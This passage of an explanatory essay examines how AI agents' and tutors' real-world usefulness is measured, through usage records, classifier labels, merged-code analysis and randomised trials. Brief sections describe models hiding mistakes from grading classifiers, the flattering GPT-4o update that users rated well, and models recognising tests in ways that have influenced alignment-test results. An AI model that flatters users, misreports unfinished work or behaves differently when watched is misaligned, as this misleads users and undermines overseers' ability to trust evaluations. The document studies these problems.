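OpenAI's time bands remove part of this problem, since they compare two-to-four-hour tasks only with each other. But tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. In a hypothetical band with only two kinds of task, agents might succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving code tasks. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the band's success rate would rise from about 30% to 47% with no change in the agents.

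Something like this may have happened to a lesser degree. OpenAI's September study found that researchers used agents more for every kind of work between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring. It also found that they delegated more high-level and long tasks, which should have lowered success rates. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The doubling from 23% to 46% could therefore overstate or understate the agents' improvement.

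To find out, OpenAI could save a random set of delegated tasks and run both old and new agents on them, so that both face the same realistic mix. This would work only for tasks where the company can restore the files and systems as they were, and where no researcher has to answer questions along the way. OpenAI could avoid having to restore anything by randomly assigning each new task to an old or new agent.

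### What Anthropic's records add

In its January Economic Index, Anthropic reported how often Claude succeeded at different kinds of work, based on a million conversations with Claude and a million transcripts from software that connects to it. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude succeeded less often on more complex tasks, and that Anthropic roughly halved its forecasts of productivity growth as a result.

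Anthropic also estimated how much of each occupation Claude can perform by weighting each task by its success rate and its importance in the job. For example, suppose people use Claude for both of an occupation's two equally important tasks, and it succeeds at 90% of one and 40% of the other. The estimate is then 65%, whereas counting every task that anybody has tried would give 100%. The weighted estimate is better, but the 90% comes from people who chose to use Claude for that task, perhaps because their version of it was unusually simple.

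The success rate also depends on who is using Claude, so it doesn't measure Claude's ability alone. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that in Anthropic's March edition, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after Anthropic controlled for the type of task, the model, the country and the use case. Experienced users may have learned to write better requests, or people for whom Claude worked badly may have given up within six months, leaving the satisfied ones.

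Records of how independently a model works have a similar problem. In the June edition, a classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, its agent for general office work. About two thirds of that difference arose because people doing the same tasks delegated more in Claude Code. The median conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Model choice explains only part of the difference in autonomy, because Sonnet also scored 0.26 points higher in Claude Code. A long exchange with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the model needed so much supervision.

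Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models, more trusting users and a change in the tasks could each have contributed. If Anthropic is right about the overhang, records of use understate what models could do. The records can't show by how much, because they contain no results for tasks people kept for themselves.

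The people in the records also have a different mix of jobs from the workforce. Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and Anthropic says these occupations account for a similarly large share of Claude use. People in transport, construction and food preparation were underrepresented. An average over all sessions therefore gives programmers' work far more weight than its share of the economy.

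### Failures that leave no record

People who have seen a model fail at a kind of task may stop asking it to do that task, so records of use leave out the failures that would have followed. Others give up halfway and do the work themselves. Their sessions can look the same in the records as those of people who got what they needed and left without saying so.

Excluding unclear cases like these can change the result a lot. Suppose 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 30 are unclear. A company that leaves out the unclear ones will report 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 70%. If the unclear tasks failed more often than the clear ones, the true rate is below 57%. Readers can work out this range only if the company publishes the number of cases it excluded, and OpenAI's September study doesn't give that number.

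Repeated attempts also make success rates ambiguous. If a user fails twice, starts a new session each time and succeeds on the third attempt, the success rate is 33% counted by session and 100% counted by task. Both are correct, but someone who pays for each attempt would want to know the rate per session, while someone who only needs the result might care about the rate per task.

Some failures appear only after a session has ended. A program may run correctly at first and lose data a month later. To catch such failures, a company would have to follow the work over time, which requires keeping more information about its users for longer.

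### Errors in the labels

A classifier can mistake a confident report of success for success itself. Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the share of real successes that the classifier labels as successes, and *b* the share of failures that it also labels as successes. The measured rate is then

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If the true rate is 30%, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the measured rate is 34%. As long as *a* and *b* stay the same, such errors make real changes look smaller. If the true rate rises by 20 points, the measured rate rises by only 16 (20 × (0.9 − 0.1)).

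*b* may change from one model to the next. Newer models may describe unfinished work more convincingly, or hide mistakes where a classifier is unlikely to detect them. If *b* rises from 0.1 to 0.25 while the agent gets no better, the measured rate goes from 34% to 44.5%. The concern is realistic, because after researchers calibrated the Remote Labor Index's AI judges on older models, the judges overrated newer ones. A company should check its classifier again for each new model. Once it knows *a* and *b*, it can calculate the true rate as (measured rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). OpenAI's September study gives no error rate for its classifier.

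Users' reactions are an imperfect measure of success, since people may approve work they haven't checked. Difficulty labels can also be wrong. If a classifier reads the whole session before estimating how long the task would take a person, it may judge the task to be harder because the agent struggled with it. Some failures on easy tasks would then be counted as failures on hard ones, and success would seem to fall more steeply with difficulty than it does.

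### Work on the Codex repository

Epoch AI studied finished code instead of private conversations. OpenAI develops its coding agent Codex in a public repository, where anyone can read the merged changes. Epoch AI collected 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors. For each pull request, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to make the same change without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate.

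The models read each pull request's description, a sample of the changed code and some details of its history. Epoch AI told them to consider each change's difficulty as well as its length, since renaming something in 500 places is quick while 60 subtle lines can take a day. It excluded six pull requests that brought in code written elsewhere or restored earlier work. It then split each estimate of hours evenly across the days the contributor had worked on the change, and added up each person's hours for each day.

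| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | Days worth at least 12 hours | Days worth at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No engineer can do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so the last column looks like strong evidence that AI did part of the work. The earliest figure represents two days and the latest about 69. The rise from late 2025 is much too large to be chance if the days are independent, but they may not be, because a few very productive engineers could account for many of them.

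The 24-hour limit is less firm than it looks. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates are twice too high, a "24-hour" day contained 12 hours of work, which a person can do. Engineers may also record a week's work on a single day. Both problems also existed in 2025, so they don't easily explain the growth. If the growth isn't real, a better explanation is that AI-written code is longer or more elaborate than it needs to be and the judges count the excess as work.

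Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler, rather than spend 30 hours on a change that took them a day with it. Longer or more complex code also isn't necessarily more valuable.

Every change in this dataset had been accepted into a project, a standard that many test-passing fixes failed in METR's merge study. But the dataset omits rejected work, so the analysis gives no success rate for the agents. A merged change also doesn't show how much guidance the agent needed, so the analysis is evidence about what engineers and agents produce together.

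### What outsiders can check

Anyone can repeat the Codex analysis, because the code is public and Epoch AI has published its instructions to the judges. Researchers could have engineers estimate the times for a random sample of changes, or apply the same method to projects whose contributors use less AI. Outsiders can only partly check the Economic Index, because they can reanalyse Anthropic's published monthly totals but can't relabel the conversations. For OpenAI's success rates, outsiders have the published percentages and a description of the method.

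The companies are therefore grading their own products, often with their own models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a measure by which Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is the share of tasks completed without intervention. Some published figures are unflattering, such as OpenAI's 25% for serving code, but outsiders can't tell which results a company chose not to publish.

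Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a company's evidence when it gives them access. METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of problems including its sample size and question framing. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

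Readers still can't check most of that assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it didn't want to reveal confidential information to other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR accepts no payment for such work, but Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that AI companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

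Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They could label a random sample of sessions themselves, count the cases that the company excluded, and run older and newer models on the same saved tasks. They could then publish the error rates and totals without revealing any conversations.

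## What do randomised trials in real settings add?

Records of everyday use can't show how the same people would have done without a model, and people who choose to use one often differ from those who don't. In the 2025–26 school year, 6,000 pupils in Arizona had access to Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week on it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.11 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Goblins may have caused the difference, or the regular users may have been keener on maths to begin with.

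### What chance assignment does

Let Y₁ be a pupil's score with the tutor and Y₀ the same pupil's score without it. The difference between the average user and the average non-user is

E[Y₁ | user] − E[Y₀ | non-user] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | user] + (E[Y₀ | user] − E[Y₀ | non-user]).

The first term on the right is the tutor's effect on its users. The bracket is how much higher they would have scored than non-users without it. If users would have scored 70 without the tutor, non-users score 60, and the tutor adds 2 points, users end up 12 points ahead and the tutor looks six times as effective as it is.

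In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which pupils get the tutor. Both groups then contain about the same mix of keen and reluctant pupils, so the bracket is zero on average. Researchers can also randomise tasks rather than people, which stops anyone from giving the model only the work that suits it.

A trial's result describes people with access to a tool, as in the Oxford trial of medical advice, rather than the model alone. Even an excellent AI tutor has no effect if no pupil opens it. The effect also depends on the school, since a mediocre tutor may have a large effect where there are too few teachers.

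### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none, but they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

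The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own times. The researchers defined the effect of AI as

S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time without AI) − 1.

In the study, developers took an estimated 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by about 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by about 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning 38%.

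The raw averages gave a larger slowdown of 34%. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for this. Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so a small trial can need such a correction.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. With only 16 developers,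 the evidence for any one explanation is weak.

The result also depended on what was measured. Some earlier field studies counted lines of code or finished changes and found gains of 14% to 51%. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. Because tasks took 19% longer with AI, that is roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 / 1.19), so a study that counted lines would have reported a gain. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before the coin flip.

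The trial is good evidence that these tools slowed these developers down on projects they knew well. It doesn't show that the models were useless to developers in general, since someone new to a project has more to gain from help. It is also weak evidence about later models, because a more reliable model would need less checking. The finding about mistaken beliefs may stay relevant for longer than the slowdown itself. These developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take more time, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

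### Losing the control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks for $50 an hour. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
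| Ten who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI probably sped up these developers' work by early 2026, largely because of what the developers told the researchers. It calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

The trial had trouble because more developers now refused to work without AI. Those who expected AI to help them most were the least willing to do half their tasks without it, so the trial lost the people who probably gained the most. This makes the estimated speed-up too small.

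Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 14.4, a saving of 28%. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the measured saving is only 10%.

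The lower pay probably made both problems worse, since developers gave up less money by refusing. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more. Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining times without AI are too short, which again hides part of the speed-up.

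Other problems could push the estimate either way. A developer may start an agent, work on something else for 40 minutes, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. If the developer records 50 minutes, the trial understates the time AI saved. Recording ten minutes leaves out any time lost switching between tasks. Some developers also reported that the quality of their work differed with and without AI. The recorded times understate AI's benefit if developers used it to write extra tests and documentation, and overstate it if they accepted worse code.

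METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data to gauge how much the trial might have missed. The overall speed-up in the data was about 6%, and it rose to about 20% when the analyst deliberately favoured high values for the missing developers and tasks. The higher figure is hypothetical because nobody timed the tasks that developers withheld.

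### Designs that people will agree to

METR considered several remedies. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more developers would refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Giving everyone the same task would also stop developers from choosing tasks, but the trial would then no longer cover their own work.

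METR (2026) also surveyed people, asking separately how much AI had increased their speed and how much it had increased the value of what they produced. The distinction is useful because AI can help someone finish many things that weren't worth doing. METR considers surveys a flawed complement to experiments, and its own 2025 trial is the best evidence that they are flawed.

The newest trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), had every participant use AI on the same task. It randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times (8/4.4).

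Nobody in this trial has to give up AI, so participants have much less reason to refuse to take part. But the trial doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 saved a lot of time, Fable 5 saves even more, but if Opus 4.6 slowed people down, part of the 1.8 only makes up for that. The trial was also a pilot with a single task, making a script run faster. Progress on that task is easy to measure, but much research lacks such a clear goal.

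### Three trials of AI tutors

Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) randomly chose half of 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone to use Google's Gemini in some lessons. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) randomly chose school grades in Tennessee to use the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial maths sessions. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) randomly gave half of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland an AI study assistant for their courses.

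| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 aged 13 or over | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Model or tool | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Khanmigo | Assistant built on GPT-4o |
| Length | About eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Control group | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial teaching, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
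| Use | 69% reached 12 hours | Median student wrote to it on a third of practice days | About 15% used it at all |
| Outcome | Independent maths test | School district's maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, teachers planned each lesson and introduced its goals, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the teacher then led a class discussion. The control teachers had received the same training, so the training alone can't explain the gain. Google ran the trial on its own product, but an outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The interval for the gain is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most.

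The 0.26 is the average effect on every pupil in the chosen classes, including those who used Gemini very little. Google and Fab AI also estimate that 12 hours of use raised scores by 0.38 SD. Dividing 0.258 by 0.69, the share of pupils who reached 12 hours, gives a figure close to that. But this calculation assumes that pupils who used Gemini for less than 12 hours gained nothing. Their estimate of 0.016 SD per hour implies a gain of only about 0.19 SD from 12 hours.

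Pupils in Tennessee had to attend sessions in which Khanmigo was one click away and gave hints instead of answers. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all the pupils' messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen pupil, but most pupils don't use it that way.

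The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so practice may explain all of them. The trial can't separate the effect of practice from that of the tutor, Khanmigo, because it changed both at once. Many control pupils also used practice software, so Oreopoulos and Low measured how the whole programme compared with what the schools already did. A third group with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo would have isolated the tutor's effect.

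### The puzzle of the lower grades

The Maryland result is harder to explain. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, objects in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that so little use could hardly cause such a large effect. About 40% of the students who tried the assistant had just one session. If the whole effect came through the 15% who used it, their grades must have fallen by about

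0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD,

which would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. The share of users in sections of the same course may differ from 15%, but even the smaller estimate for all courses, 0.29 SD, implies a fall of 1.9 SD.

Either the trial affected students who never opened the assistant, or something other than the assistant lowered the grades. Instructors who had the assistant may have taught differently. Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 SD, which could happen if those instructors set fewer of them. Chance differences between instructors could also explain the lower grades, since one strict grader can lower the average of a whole class. The estimate for all courses was significant only at the 10% level.

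According to Bartanen, most courses had practically no use, and one or two science and technology courses accounted for much of the total. Comparing grades across courses could therefore show whether students' conversations with the assistant caused the fall in grades. If grades fell just as far in courses where hardly anyone used the assistant, those conversations were not the cause.

The assistant also rarely acted as a tutor. It gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer by the end of the term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Students in the control classes could presumably still use ChatGPT or other public chatbots, so the trial may have tested the effect of adding another chatbot to the ones students already had. It is becoming hard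 to find a control group that doesn't use AI, which was also a problem in METR's second trial.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a later trial that found the opposite effect, a gain of 0.32 SD with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The trial's main outcome was typically a supervised paper exam, which measures what students can do without AI. A course grade may also include homework and participation, so a fall in participation can lower it even if students have learned just as much.

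### Why the trials don't rank the models as teachers

The trials differ in their students, the teachers' role, the amount of use and what the AI was compared with. Any of these could explain the difference between Gemini's +0.26 and GPT-4o's −0.37, so it doesn't show that Gemini teaches better. The units also differ. Oreopoulos and Low measured gains against the spread of scores among all pupils in the schools, not just those in remedial sessions. If scores in the remedial group were only 70% as spread out, a gain of 0.07 SD would become 0.10 SD when measured against that group's spread.

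To compare models as teachers, researchers have to vary the model and keep the rest the same. *StudentBench* (2026) comes close. It randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American admission test for graduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. It also randomly assigned a model to each student in the AI group, without telling them which one. Every AI tutor used one prompt to plan lessons and another to teach.

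New models joined the study as they became available, so students who got a newer model may have been recruited later. A fair comparison of two models should use only students who joined while both were available. The researchers also tested whether each AI tutor was equivalent to human tutors without correcting for the number of tests, which raises the chance that at least one tutor passes by luck. Finally, the design measures how well a model teaches students who have come for tutoring, so it can't show whether pupils in an ordinary classroom would ask it anything.

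### Time, numbers and replaced models

Trials are expensive because people differ from one another far more than most tools change them. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% level, a simple trial with two equal groups needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people in each group. That is about 230 for an effect of 0.26, but 3,200 for an effect of 0.07. Two good tutors might differ by only 0.05, and detecting that would take almost 6,300 students per tutor.

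Assigning whole classes raises the number further, because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar scores. The multiplier is 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 37 pupils in a class and ρ at 0.1, the multiplier is 4.6, so the 230 becomes about 1,060. Testing pupils beforehand reduces the number, which is one reason the Sierra Leone trial could use fewer than 900 in each group.

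METR's first trial was much smaller, but its developers worked about 490 hours in total. At $150 an hour, their pay comes to roughly $74,000, not counting the researchers' time. With a benchmark, researchers can test a new model on the same 246 tasks without paying developers.

By the time a trial's results are published, developers have often replaced the model. The researchers in Sierra Leone finished collecting data on 10 December 2025, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, and their report is dated 15 May 2026. They consider this much faster than usual. Google changed the model during the trial, on 18 November, and the researchers let classes use the new version, as any school would. They therefore measured the effect of a changing product and can't say how much each version contributed. The Maryland trial took place in autumn 2025, and its results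 were published in October 2026, a month after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. METR's pilot was quicker, but Humanity's First Exam, from Google, had included Fable 5.2 six days before METR published its result for Fable 5.

The 19% slowdown depended partly on how often the models of early 2025 were wrong, so that finding can go out of date with the next release. Pupils' reluctance to ask for help depends less on the model, so that finding goes out of date more slowly. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically beside each exercise in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it.

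## When is a controlled test better than a realistic one?

Benchmarks are quicker than field trials but less like real work. Psychologists argued for decades over a similar choice, whether to study people in laboratories or in ordinary life.

### Psychology's older argument

*Keep it real* explains that the psychologist Egon Brunswik accused other psychologists of a double standard, because they sampled people to generalise to a population but picked the tasks by hand. Brunswik wanted them to sample tasks and situations as well, in proportion to how often these occur in the setting of interest, and called this "representative design". The usual alternative, "systematic design", is to choose a few variables and vary them deliberately.

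Benchmarks often have the same double standard, and it can make a score much less certain than it looks. Suppose that a model's success rate averages 50% but varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points. If a tester picks *k* tasks at random and runs each one *n* times, the standard error of the average is

√(0.09/*k* + 0.16/(*k* × *n*)).

Here 0.09 is the variance between tasks (0.3²) and 0.16 is the average variance between runs of the same task. With 200 runs in total, running ten tasks 20 times each gives a standard error of 9.9 points, while running 200 tasks once each gives 3.5. Even unlimited runs of the same ten tasks would only reduce the error to 9.5 points. If the tester picked the tasks by hand, the formula doesn't apply, because the tasks don't represent any particular kind of work.

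Systematic design can also break links that exist in real life. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, which applies Brunswik's ideas to test cases for symptom-checking apps, gives age as an example. Older people have a higher risk of certain diseases, but if test writers vary age independently of disease, that link disappears and someone who sensibly takes age into account gains nothing from it.

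Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" for the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of an observer guessing a person's age. Grey hair correlates with age, and the observer may rely on it more or less than the correlation justifies. In Brunswik's terms, a shortcut is a cue whose ecological validity disappears outside the test.

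Representative design is the right way to find out how often a model will succeed at a certain kind of work, but it is much less helpful for finding out why. In a natural sample the cues occur together, so a tester who sees a model give good advice to older patients can't tell whether it relied on their age, their symptoms or their medical history. To find out, the tester has to write unnatural cases in which these cues vary separately.

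In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments against the complaint that their results don't generalise, arguing that researchers often don't intend them to. They may want to test a theory's prediction about what will happen in the laboratory, or to show that something can occur even if it rarely does. Pfungst's tests of Clever Hans were artificial experiments of this kind, because they used questioners who didn't know the answer, which is rare outside an experiment.

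Mook added that an artificial setting can make a generalisation more convincing. For example, a model that solves a problem without tools or space to write out its working will probably also solve it with them. But his defence of artificial settings applies only to researchers who are testing an explanation. It doesn't cover a company that quotes a bar exam score as evidence that its model is ready for legal work, because that is a claim about the world outside the test.

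In *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, Banaji and Crowder (1989) attacked researchers who had left the laboratory to study memory in everyday life. They argued that a lifelike method doesn't guarantee that the results will apply to life, and imagined an "everyday chemistry movement" whose members studied rising dough and rusting armour instead of using test tubes. Everybody would like a lifelike method with general results, but if they had to choose, Banaji and Crowder preferred an artificial method with general results to a lifelike one with narrow results.

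One of their examples concerns feelings and memory. Early researchers who asked people about real events, such as a Christmas holiday, typically found that people remembered pleasant things better than unpleasant ones. Researchers who used material made in the laboratory found that people remembered both pleasant and unpleasant things better than neutral ones. The evidence from real events was flawed because people may have gone over the pleasant memories more often since. Records of AI use have a similar flaw, because users decide which tasks a model gets.

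A reply, *On the demise of everyday memory* (1991), objected to the comparison with chemistry because people, unlike chemicals, adapt to their surroundings, choose them and change them. The objection also applies to language models to some extent. Yeast works the same way in a bakery and a laboratory, but a model may behave differently if it can tell whether it is in a test or in real use. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) had already argued that an experiment's external validity depends on the meaning people give to the setting and to their actions, rather than on how lifelike the setting looks.

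The same paper pointed out that whether laboratory results generalise is an empirical question. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field research on 38 topics in 1999 and found a lot of agreement. Few similar comparisons exist yet for language models, and some, such as METR's merge study, are less encouraging.

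The phrase "ecological validity" has lost the meaning Brunswik gave it. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, found that psychologists apply it to materials, tasks, settings, results and even theories. Psychologists often use it to dismiss an experiment, and seldom explain how they judged ecological validity. Holleman and colleagues recommend naming the specific context a researcher wants to study instead of using the phrase. That context can be a laboratory. A strange room is a good place to study how children behave in a strange situation, though not how they behave at home.

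This advice also applies to AI. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use realistic paid work, yet leading models have scored far higher on GDPval. A law firm or a film studio therefore can't rely on the label "realistic" and has to check whether each test's tasks, background information and standard of judging match its own.

### What control costs and what it buys

| | Controlled test | Measurement in real use |
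|---|---|---|
| Finding a cause | Testers can change one thing at a time | Many things change together unless researchers randomise |
| Repeating it | Testers can run the same items again | Users, tools and tasks have changed by then |
| Comparing models | Every model gets the same tasks | Users often choose both the model and the task |
| Cost | Expensive to write, cheap to run again | Trials are expensive every time, while records are cheap for the company that holds them |
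| Privacy | Testers can invent the cases | Somebody has to handle real people's conversations |
| Rare or dangerous behaviour | Testers can create the situation deliberately | Researchers have to wait for it, and the harm may be real |

The last row is the strongest reason to keep controlled tests, and some arithmetic shows why. How often a model misbehaves overall is

(how often the situation arises) × (how often the model misbehaves in it).

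Suppose a situation arises in one conversation in a million, and the model misbehaves in 10% of such cases. The overall failure rate is then one in ten million, so a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten failures daily. A random sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including even one failure, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations. A tester who sets up the situation 30 times has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9³⁰).

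A controlled test, however, covers only situations the tester has thought of, and its result doesn't show how often they arise. A model that fails 10% of the time in a contrived test could fail ten times a day in real use, or once in a century.

### An update that users liked

Approval from real users can mislead a company, as a case from April 2025 shows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The updated model was too eager to please people, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts.

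OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured this kind of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts and released the update.

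The A/B test was realistic, since actual users were having their own conversations. But it mainly measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. It also wasn't independent of the training, because OpenAI had rewarded the model partly for answers that earn a thumbs-up and normally used thumbs-up ratings as one signal in judging A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be likely to pass.

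A simple controlled test might have detected the problem. A tester could give the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its assessments. If the model consistently rates the user's plan more favourably, it is flattering the user, because only the plan's stated owner has changed. Records of ordinary use contain hardly any such pairs.

The case only partly supports controlled tests. OpenAI's existing ones also missed the problem, which the company recognised after two days of monitoring early use, including user reports. Staff had discussed the risk before, but the release tests did not cover it. OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, which can stop the same failure from returning.

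### Models that recognise a test

Controlled tests of behaviour also have a weakness, because a model may notice that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this at OpenAI by having GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and classify each as real use or a test. It labelled as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations.

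The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Some of the 5.4% were understandable mistakes, because the users were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily produce a different result. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all problems from the AIME maths competition as test questions, but a maths problem has the same answer whether or not it is part of a test. The risk of a distorted result is greater when testers want to know whether a model will lie, cheat or exceed its instructions. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

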